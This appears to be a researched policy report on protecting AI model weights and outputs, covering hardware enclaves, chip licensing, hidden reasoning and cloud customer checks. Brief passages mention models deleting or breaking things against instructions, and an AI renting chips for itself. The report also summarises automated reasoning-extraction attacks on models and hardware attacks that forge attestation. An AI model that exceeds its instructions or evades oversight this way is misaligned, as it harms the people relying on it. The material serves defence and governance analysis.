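### What the manufacturers will fix

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its memory encryption. It did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against Battering RAM, but a year later DDRop forged attestation in that mode. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the next attack, and listed three recent generations of its server processors as affected.

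AMD planned no fixes either, as it stated in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) for Battering RAM and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. Even a willing manufacturer could do little for chips already in use, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

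The companies respond differently when the fault is in software they can update. Researchers at ETH Zurich found Fabricked, an attack on AMD's chips that a malicious cloud company could carry out without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and could forge attestation. AMD's threat model includes a dishonest operator, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates the company has released or plans to release. AMD has also fixed one fault that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack out of scope.

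Schneier rejects the manufacturers' defence because he thinks physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. Buyers have good reason to agree with him, since the industry sells confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. Intel can fairly reply that it published the limits years ago. Neither company intends to fix this weakness in the chips it has already sold, which matters to a developer deciding where to send its weights.

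### Rented machines and machines in an adversary's hands

How much these attacks matter depends on who can open the server. A customer who rents a machine over the internet has no physical access to its memory modules, and a TEE on that machine also protects against intruders who take over the host's software. The remaining risk comes from people who do have physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues name technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a data centre to let them in. DDRop needs only one visit of a few minutes, and the attacker can do the rest through software. Locked racks, cameras and staff who work in pairs would help more against such a visitor than another layer of encryption.

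An adversary who has bought, stolen or smuggled the server faces none of these obstacles. They have unlimited time and can try again after a failure, and the equipment costs a tiny fraction of the server's price. A developer that releases a key to such a machine should expect to lose the weights. The TEE may still delay the theft, especially by people without electronics skills, but states and well-funded criminal groups can hire people who have them.

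The developer therefore needs to know where the machine is, and ordinary attestation doesn't establish this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research on attested connections led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The fault affects Meta's Private Processing, among other systems. A developer could similarly be tricked into sending its key elsewhere after checking a server in a guarded data centre.

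One remedy is to list the individual processors known to be in secure buildings and release keys only to those. Intel suggests that platform owners use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects have begun to introduce such lists or to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud. These measures make the hardware lock much stronger, but the developer must again trust the cloud company, at least to guard the building and report honestly what is in it. Location tracking built into the chips would depend less on the company's word, but Barnett and colleagues give it their lowest readiness grade.

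### Models that run only on particular hardware

A TEE protects a key, so the protection fails once the key or the decrypted weights leak. Another approach is to train or alter the model so that its weights work well only on certain chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford et al., 2024) explores two kinds of lock that do this.

The simpler kind makes the model give poor answers after quantisation, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Users of the leaked LLaMA quantised it, but a thief who stole a protected model would need hardware that can run it at full precision. The other kind ties the model to a trait of the intended chip, such as how many clock cycles the chip takes for an arithmetic operation, so that the model doesn't work properly on a chip with different timing.

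Such locks are useful because they continue to work after a leak. They need no key server or connection to the developer, and Clifford and colleagues report that the locks add very little work or delay on the right hardware. Developers could also combine them with a TEE, so that a thief who defeats the TEE still has to find suitable chips.

However, Clifford and colleagues aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient rather than impossible. A lock tied to a type of chip doesn't stop a thief who owns that type, and AI developers tend to use the same few GPUs as everyone else. Software can imitate the chip, though the model then usually runs much more slowly. A thief can also repair the model by training it further, which worked against the older scrambling methods that Wang and colleagues tested. A lock tied to a single chip would exclude other owners of the same type, but the developer would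 need a separate version of the model for every chip and a new version whenever a chip failed.

These locks are most useful where the intended hardware is rare. They could give real protection to a government laboratory with its own chip design, but would do little for a company that serves customers on ordinary H100s.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A licence can also control the chip, whatever model it runs. Before the chip does any large calculation, it checks for a digital licence signed by its manufacturer or a regulator. The licence covers a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. Smuggled chips would stop working within months because nobody would renew their licences.

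James Petrie's 2024 design for "offline licensing" would deliver the licence as a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The design could work on existing chips after a firmware update, and it relies on security features that the H100 already appears to have. Petrie acknowledges that it is vulnerable to physical attack but argues that such attacks may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

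The strongest reason for such licences is that they also restrict outsiders who train their own models, which locking a model cannot do. Licences could make some exports safer too, because the seller could revoke the licences of chips that turned up in the wrong place.

A recent attack on an older Nvidia card suggests that owners can sometimes undo restrictions built into a chip. In 2021 Nvidia introduced the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that used the same chip as the A100, its leading AI accelerator at the time. Nvidia had switched off many of the chip's features and left only 8 of its roughly 80 gigabytes of memory usable. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher who publishes as Kate says she restored most of these features by disturbing the chip's power supply. She also says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, designed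 the circuit board she used.

The restored card beat an ordinary A100 by about 20% on one benchmark, but several functions that matter in a data centre remain untested or incomplete. Restoring each card took between one and 48 hours and required physical work and individual adjustment. Restoring 10,000 cards one at a time would take between 14 months and 55 years, although many people could work in parallel. This only partly supports Petrie's argument about scale, because someone who wants to run a stolen model may need just a few chips, and an attack usually gets faster with practice.

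Nvidia recorded the restrictions in tiny fuses that can be blown once and never repaired. Kate also argues that blowing a fuse should only ever add restrictions, but on this chip it could also remove them. A licensing scheme that follows her rule would be harder to undo, but manufacturers cannot correct the fuses in chips they have already sold.

Licences carry risks even if nobody breaks them. Whoever issues them can switch off other people's computers, so a mistake, a political dispute or a break-in at the issuer could disable computers at hospitals and businesses as well as those of smugglers. Foreign buyers would have reason to prefer chips without such a switch. A licence that covers only the amount of computing would also let a stolen model run on the same chip as readily as a lawful one.

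Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness grade to hardware mechanisms that monitor or restrict what chips do. They give the highest grade to data-centre controls, including switches that shut chips down. These are easier to build because the site and its staff protect the switch, but they require a cooperative operator or an authority that can enter the site. Chips designed to run models but not to train them efficiently receive a grade in between. They would make it harder to fine-tune a stolen model, but not to run it unmodified.

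Better physical protection is coming to some chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a family of chips with a layer of sensors on the back that detects physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". AMD is aiming the chips at defence systems, networking and financial equipment, but the largest language models run on other hardware.

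## Limiting what rivals can learn from a model's outputs

Even if a developer protects its model's weights, a rival can still train a student model on the model's answers. Developers have therefore begun to restrict outputs by hiding the model's reasoning, and researchers have tried altering the rest of the output so that a student learns less from it.

Hidden reasoning is a form of DRM for outputs. The customer pays for the reasoning and gets a better answer from it, but can't read it or use it for anything else.

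### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Suppose someone asks a model how many 14-seat minibuses a school needs to take 150 pupils on a trip. In its reasoning, the model divides 150 by 14, gets about 10.7, calculates that ten buses would leave ten pupils behind, and rounds up to 11. A student model trained on this reasoning can learn to imitate the division and the check that follows it, while one trained only on the answer has to infer the method.

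The difference also shows in the mathematics of training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set out the usual form of distillation, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For questions *q*ᵢ and the teacher's responses *r*ᵢ, training minimises

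*L* = − Σᵢ Σₜ log *P*(*r*ᵢ,ₜ | *q*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ,<ₜ)

Here *P* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's *t*-th token, given the question and all the earlier tokens of the response. Each token adds one term to the sum, which gives the student one small correction. The answer "11" alone provides one or two corrections, while sixty tokens of reasoning add sixty more, many at points where the student might have gone wrong.

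A model's reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and it shows how the model uses a tool or recovers from a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum counts collecting this reasoning among the most urgent kinds of adversarial distillation. Hiding the reasoning protects less when a task needs little of it, such as translating a short letter, because the answer contains nearly everything worth copying.

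### Encrypted blocks

OpenAI calls the hidden text protected reasoning. Hiding it would be easy if every conversation ended after one answer, but models now often work in several steps. For example, a customer's program might send a model a software fault to fix. The model reasons for a while, then requests a test. The program runs the test on the customer's computer and sends back the result, perhaps several minutes later. The model now needs its earlier reasoning, or it will have to work out again what the test was for.

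The provider could store the model's reasoning until the program sends its next request. Or it can encrypt the reasoning and send it to the program as a block of unreadable characters, which the program sends back with that request. The provider then decrypts the block with a key that never leaves its servers, and the model continues from where it stopped.

Encryption keeps the reasoning secret from the customer who holds it. A check code in the block lets the provider detect any changes, so the customer can't insert false reasoning for the model to follow. The provider also doesn't have to keep a copy, which suits hospitals, banks and other customers who don't want an outside company to store their data.

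Encrypted reasoning is better protected than an encrypted film or an encrypted model on a phone, because the customer's machine never holds the key or the decrypted text. But the model that reads the reasoning also writes to the customer, so secrecy also depends on the model not repeating what it has read.

Providers' systems accepted blocks outside the conversation, account or model that had produced them, a weakness that came to light in 2026, but the encryption itself was not broken. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators of a campaign that began by early July did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

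### Binding a block to its context

The repair is to make each block usable only where it belongs. One way to do this is to store a hash of the context with the reasoning, much as attestation uses a hash of the software:

*c* = *H*(account, model, earlier messages)

When the block comes back, the provider computes *c* again from the new request and uses the reasoning only if the two values match.

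Neither company's public description covers the mathematics, but the effects are similar. The table draws on KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and on OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) for OpenAI.

| Boundary | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of the context | With GPT-6.2, editing a message makes the system discard the reasoning that came after it |
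| Model | Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the reasoning of recent ones | Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the reasoning of GPT-6.2 |
| Account | With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the request can use the reasoning | OpenAI closed a route that could have exposed another user's encrypted reasoning |

Binding makes some ordinary programming harder. A program may shorten old messages when a conversation grows too long, let its user correct an earlier typing error, or hand easy steps to a cheaper model. If any of these changes breaks the match, the model loses its reasoning and has to redo the work or continue without it. Several developers had to modify their software to fit Anthropic's new rules, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic applied one rule only to new accounts, which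 spared established customers some of this trouble but left its coverage incomplete.

### The companies' measurements

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine binding with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious text. Anthropic uses two to look for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI checks its models' inputs and outputs, including data they pass to outside tools. It also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning while still explaining their answers. Both companies look for coordinated groups of accounts and close them.

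In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude at industrial scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. On 12 October, the company published its first estimate of how well its new defences worked. According to *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), "early evidence" suggested that they had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also described this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted.

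That is a wide range. Distillers who used to collect a billion reasoning tokens in a given period would now get between 10 million and 100 million, and 100 million may still be a useful training set. The figure also covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform. As KultureGeek points out, it doesn't prove that the distillers have given up or that they aren't collecting from another provider. Any campaign that Anthropic failed to notice would presumably be missing too.

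OpenAI measured something different, the share of attacks that succeed. On 17 November it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and three days later it published the results of an internal test in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Six attacking models ran automated attacks and adapted them to the system's responses. OKdiario gives the average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
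|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If attempts are independent, an attacker would have needed about two tries to get one piece of earlier reasoning from the old system and would need about 500 with the new one. For reasoning in the current request, the number rises from about four to 110. A million attempts at a 0.2% success rate would still succeed 2,000 times, so a low rate isn't enough if someone can keep trying. But hundreds of failures per success are expensive and easy to notice, and give the provider more chances to find and close the accounts. Anthropic says it sometimes does so less than two hours after a campaign starts.

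The test compares an old model with old safeguards to a new model with new ones, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also covers only the attacks that six models came up with, and a patient human specialist might find another kind.

Outside checks have been limited. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's figures are its own measurements, not an independent audit, although external testers did try to get past the classifiers and Anthropic fixed the faults they found. Such testing can improve a filter without confirming Anthropic's claim of 90 to 99%. OpenAI's figures also come from an internal evaluation. Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes it doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

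### What a student loses without the exact reasoning

A falling extraction rate matters for proliferation only if the student model ends up less capable. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what an ordinary user sees, where summaries replace the reasoning.

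After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and learns to favour the correct ones. OKdiario reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning then led only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the student trained on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this computation is the inference budget, the amount the student may use to answer a question.

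OpenAI concludes that protecting exact reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result partly supports this, since a well-funded attacker would probably allow the student a large budget. But the evidence is weaker than the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% might suggest, because a defence can block nearly every attempt to get the exact reasoning and still leave a rival with summaries that work as well or better at smaller budgets. The comparison also doesn't measure how much either student gained over a model with no teacher, which would show how much capability had spread.

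### Rewriting outputs so that students learn less

If rivals can still train models on summaries and explanations, a provider can try to make that text less useful for training. Ma and colleagues call this anti-distillation. In their method, the provider's model, called the teacher, answers a question as usual. A second language model then rewrites the response to make the reasoning less useful for training, while keeping the final answer correct and the text coherent. The customer receives only the rewritten version.

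Writing *S* for a student trained on the original responses, *S*′ for one trained on the rewritten ones, *T* for the teacher and *T*′ for the teacher after rewriting, the method has to satisfy two conditions:

- *Acc*(*S*) − *Acc*(*S*′) > δ, so that the student loses a lot of accuracy
- *Acc*(*T*) − *Acc*(*T*′) ≤ ε, so that the customer loses little or none

The provider can't see the rival's student model, choose how it is trained or change the questions. It also has to rewrite each response before sending it, without knowing what the rival will ask next.

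The simplest version gives the rewriting model a plain-language instruction describing the goal. A stronger version searches for a better instruction automatically. One model proposes several candidates, and the researchers train stand-in students on text rewritten under each one. They score each candidate by the average accuracy those students lose, then give the scores to the proposing model, which generates new candidates. Ma and colleagues also tried optimising the changes to the text mathematically against a stand-in student. This allows finer control, but the changes may fit the stand-in too closely and do less harm to the real student.

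Ma and colleagues report that the optimised instructions reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy didn't fall and often improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they were better at learning the damaged reasoning. Earlier methods served customers much worse. One of them, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's word choices as it writes, and it often produced unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to harm a student. Another retrained the teacher's last layer, so the provider had to retrain it to adjust the defence's strength. Ma and colleagues' rewriting method can also plant a watermark that passes into the student.

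The 61.3% figure is the largest reduction, not a typical one. It also applies to a rival who learns from a single teacher and stops after supervised fine-tuning, which is the training the formula for *L* describes. A developer trying to build a leading model probably wouldn't stop there.

### What survives reinforcement learning

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nearly all earlier studies tested these defences against the wrong kind of rival, because they measured the student model straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues first checked whether a capable rival would have reason to continue with reinforcement learning, by training a range of models on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement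 learning beat both.

The order matters because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. Suppose a student model's chance *p* of solving a certain kind of problem is 1 in 1,000 per try. Its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 10% for 100 tries. If distillation raises *p* to 2%, that chance rises to 87%, and reinforcement learning usually has a correct answer to reward. The student may still answer badly most of the time, so a test at this stage would make the defence look more effective than it is.

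Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling on a small student with half a billion parameters, using three strengths of the defence.

| Strength | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as a student of the undefended teacher |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as a student of the undefended teacher |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

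At the low and mild strengths, the rival also did better than with reinforcement learning alone, so the degraded outputs were still worth stealing. The high strength worked only because it made the teacher very bad. A provider probably wouldn't accept even a 10% loss in a commercial product.

Javaheri and colleagues also examined the defence that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use, returning a summary of the reasoning along with the full answer. They reconstructed approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers and trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, these students improved about as much as students trained on the full reasoning. The tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6. They told all three companies about the results before publishing.

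This agrees fairly well with OpenAI's own study, where the advantage of exact reasoning also shrank after further training. It also makes Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% less reassuring, because that figure covers extracted reasoning tokens, not the summaries and answers that every paying customer receives.

The experiments were small, though, because limited computing power kept the students that went through both kinds of training to 3 billion parameters or fewer. The tests reported for antidistillation sampling were also all in mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where answers are hard to check, so a weakened student might recover less there. Javaheri and colleagues did not test trace rewriting, which damages the student without making the teacher worse. It might withstand reinforcement learning better than antidistillation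 sampling does, but a result measured before reinforcement learning can't show whether it would.

They suggest that analysing many requests together may be a better defence than altering each response separately. This would shift effort from protecting outputs to monitoring customers.

Distillation may also become less attractive for reasons unrelated to defences. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of model training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, explained why his company avoids it in a December speech, published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). He expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would make the reasoning a rival collects stranger and less useful. He also thinks that distilled data hides a team's own mistakes, because a few trillion tokens of it improve a model so quickly that nobody can tell whether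 the earlier training was any good. ByteDance has an interest in presenting itself as a company that doesn't copy, but Zhu also admitted that distillation is the easiest way to get a strong model within a few months.

### The cost to honest users

In February Anthropic wanted safeguards that would work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It has not fully managed this. The company puts the false positive rate of its safety system at less than 0.1%, but the share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how rare attacks are. If the rate applies to single requests, and 100 requests in a million are extraction attempts, a filter that catches all 100 could also block up to 1,000 legitimate ones. At that upper limit, about ten out of eleven blocked requests would come from honest users. If a heavy campaign raised the number of attempts to 10,000 in a million,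 about ten out of eleven blocked requests would be extraction attempts.

Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but honest customers may also have to pay when the filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic loses revenue too, and says it has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic.

Providers could further protect their models by giving less detail in answers, for instance by leaving out steps. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which both a researcher and a distiller may request. Removing steps makes the proof worse for both.

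In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the developer Andrew O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because users pay for these tokens and need them to supervise models that work on their own. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that a model has stopped following its instructions, and that someone who can read it may be able to stop the model before it deletes or breaks something. A summary gives some of this warning if it mentions the step that went wrong. The provider can still read the full text, but it doesn't watch each customer's job as closely as the customer would.

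## Checking who rents computing power

Someone who trains a new model can ignore the protections on existing ones, but needs a very large number of chips and often has to rent them. The company that owns the chips knows who is paying and how much they use, and it can cut them off at any time. A government that controls only the sale of chips has much less power, because it can't easily find out who uses a chip after export or take the chip back.

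### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their largest customers. These providers are mainly cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had already called for such checks.

The checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which only a handful of models had reached. Government and industry would then review the threshold regularly. For a customer approaching it, the provider would:

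1. Identify the company from its registration papers and list its directors and board members. It would also record the name, birth date, nationality, home address and official identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately controls the company or owns at least 25% of it.
2. Check these details against government registers, and ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
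3. Compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government. Warning signs include a place on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.
4. Report any match to the government, and keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.
5. Keep watching how much the customer uses, in case the project outgrows its stated purpose.

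Ordinary customers' files would stay with the provider. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend or end access for anyone who broke its rules. Companies on the Entity List would need a licence to rent above the threshold. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system couldn't rent chips for itself.

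The scheme leaves out smaller models, including specialised ones that already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, because checking everyone would produce too much information to be useful. It also doesn't cover running a finished model. A thief could rent enough chips to use or fine-tune stolen weights while staying far below the threshold.

### What a provider can learn without reading the work

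Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data, so they would have to recognise a large training run without seeing either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether they could, drawing partly on interviews with six providers. It distinguishes workload classification, which is finding out what kind of work a customer is doing, from compute accounting, which is estimating how many operations that work takes.

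Bills already list the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify them. Providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their machines running, and some measure how busy each chip is. The table combines the signs listed by Heim and colleagues with those in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to the Commerce Department.

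| What the provider can observe | Training a very large model | Running a model for many users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of thousands with fast connections between them | Smaller groups, possibly in several data centres |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole cluster, with regular bursts when the chips share updates | Heavy only within each small group |
| Traffic with the outside world | Little | Constant, to many different addresses |
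| Daily rhythm | Fairly steady | Dips when users are asleep |

A provider can't tell from these signs what data a model is learning from or whether it could help someone build a weapon. To find out, the provider would have to inspect the work itself or get proof from the customer. Trusted execution environments might eventually let customers give such proof without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found that the methods were still unproven in commercial use.

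Software can also sort the work automatically. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using technical data from over 3,000 jobs on a research computer. A real provider would face a harder test, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything.

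Even a 5% error rate would be a problem. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of which it should report, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs but also about 50 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check these declarations, and investigating unclear cases before reporting anyone.

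A customer could disguise training by changing its pattern of traffic or chip use, though this would probably slow the training. Even without any disguise, reinforcement learning may be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training writing answers, as it does for users.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, well above GPT-4. For a run of *C* operations on chips that can do *r* operations a second and are busy for a fraction *u* of that capacity, the number of chip-hours is:

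*C* / (*r* × *u* × 3,600)

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the customer would pay about $347 million.

A provider would very likely notice this. Heim and Egan point out that even an order for more than 512 chips usually required negotiation at the time, and that providers often built large clusters for one particular customer. They suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would come after about 14 and 23 days. The provider would end access for a customer that reached the threshold without having passed the checks.

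However, the bill doesn't show whether the chips are running at 40% of capacity. At full capacity, they could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. A cautious provider would start the checks by then, or preferably before the customer got the chips.

Suppose the customer divides the run equally among twenty providers. It can use all twenty at once, or train on one cluster for a while, save the unfinished model and move to the next.

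| | One provider | Each of twenty, at the same time | Each of twenty, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Time | 29 days | 29 days | 35 hours |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of threshold | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Bill | $347 million | $17 million | $17 million |

Nobody would see enough operations to trigger even the 50% warning. But if the customer uses all twenty at once, the clusters have to exchange updates over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. This could slow the training badly and would create outside traffic that a training cluster normally doesn't have. Moving from one provider to the next avoids that problem, but each provider then rents out 100,000 chips at once, enough to reach the threshold within a month if the customer stayed. Heim and colleagues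 therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

### US rules for cloud customers

The first US attempt at such checks targeted hackers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that they report foreign customers who trained very large models.

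Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run identification programmes for all foreign customers, however little they rented. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought this broad approach would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and the competitiveness of US companies. The proposal also left out American customers. Commerce had not finalised it when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which had required the reports on training.

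The government's later measures came mostly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether a rental customer counted as such an entity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS suspended its enforcement that May, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

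Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the Shanghai company INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

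Congress began to address this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

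Without waiting for the Senate, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

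The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of how powerful chips are. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. At 40% use, that many chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to far smaller customers than Biden's order did. It also counts capacity instead of accumulated operations, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a run between providers. In the example above, each of the twenty providers would be well over the limit with 5,000 chips. To stay under it, the customer would have to spread the run over more than 130 data centres, and BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share a workload.

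The data centre does most of the checking, but the chip seller has to make sure it happens. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Chips already installed can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to restricted companies. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

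The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US companies. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, with an exception for some preapproved companies.

Its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and a data centre that followed the advice could reasonably object to being punished.

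This measure is also narrower than the one Egan and Heim proposed. It covers only companies tied to particular countries, so an American or European group training a dangerous model faces no new check. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check domestic customers too, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Rules elsewhere mostly don't address who rents computing power. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of very large models, but its compute threshold doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could reveal an undeclared cluster but wouldn't show who was using it.

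### Private clusters, foreign clouds and resellers

Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep the same records as a cloud provider, and Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its own use internal. But a company has no need to verify its own identity, so the useful requirement is reporting to someone outside. Biden's order had required owners of the largest clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the combined full speed of 100,000 of the chips in the example.

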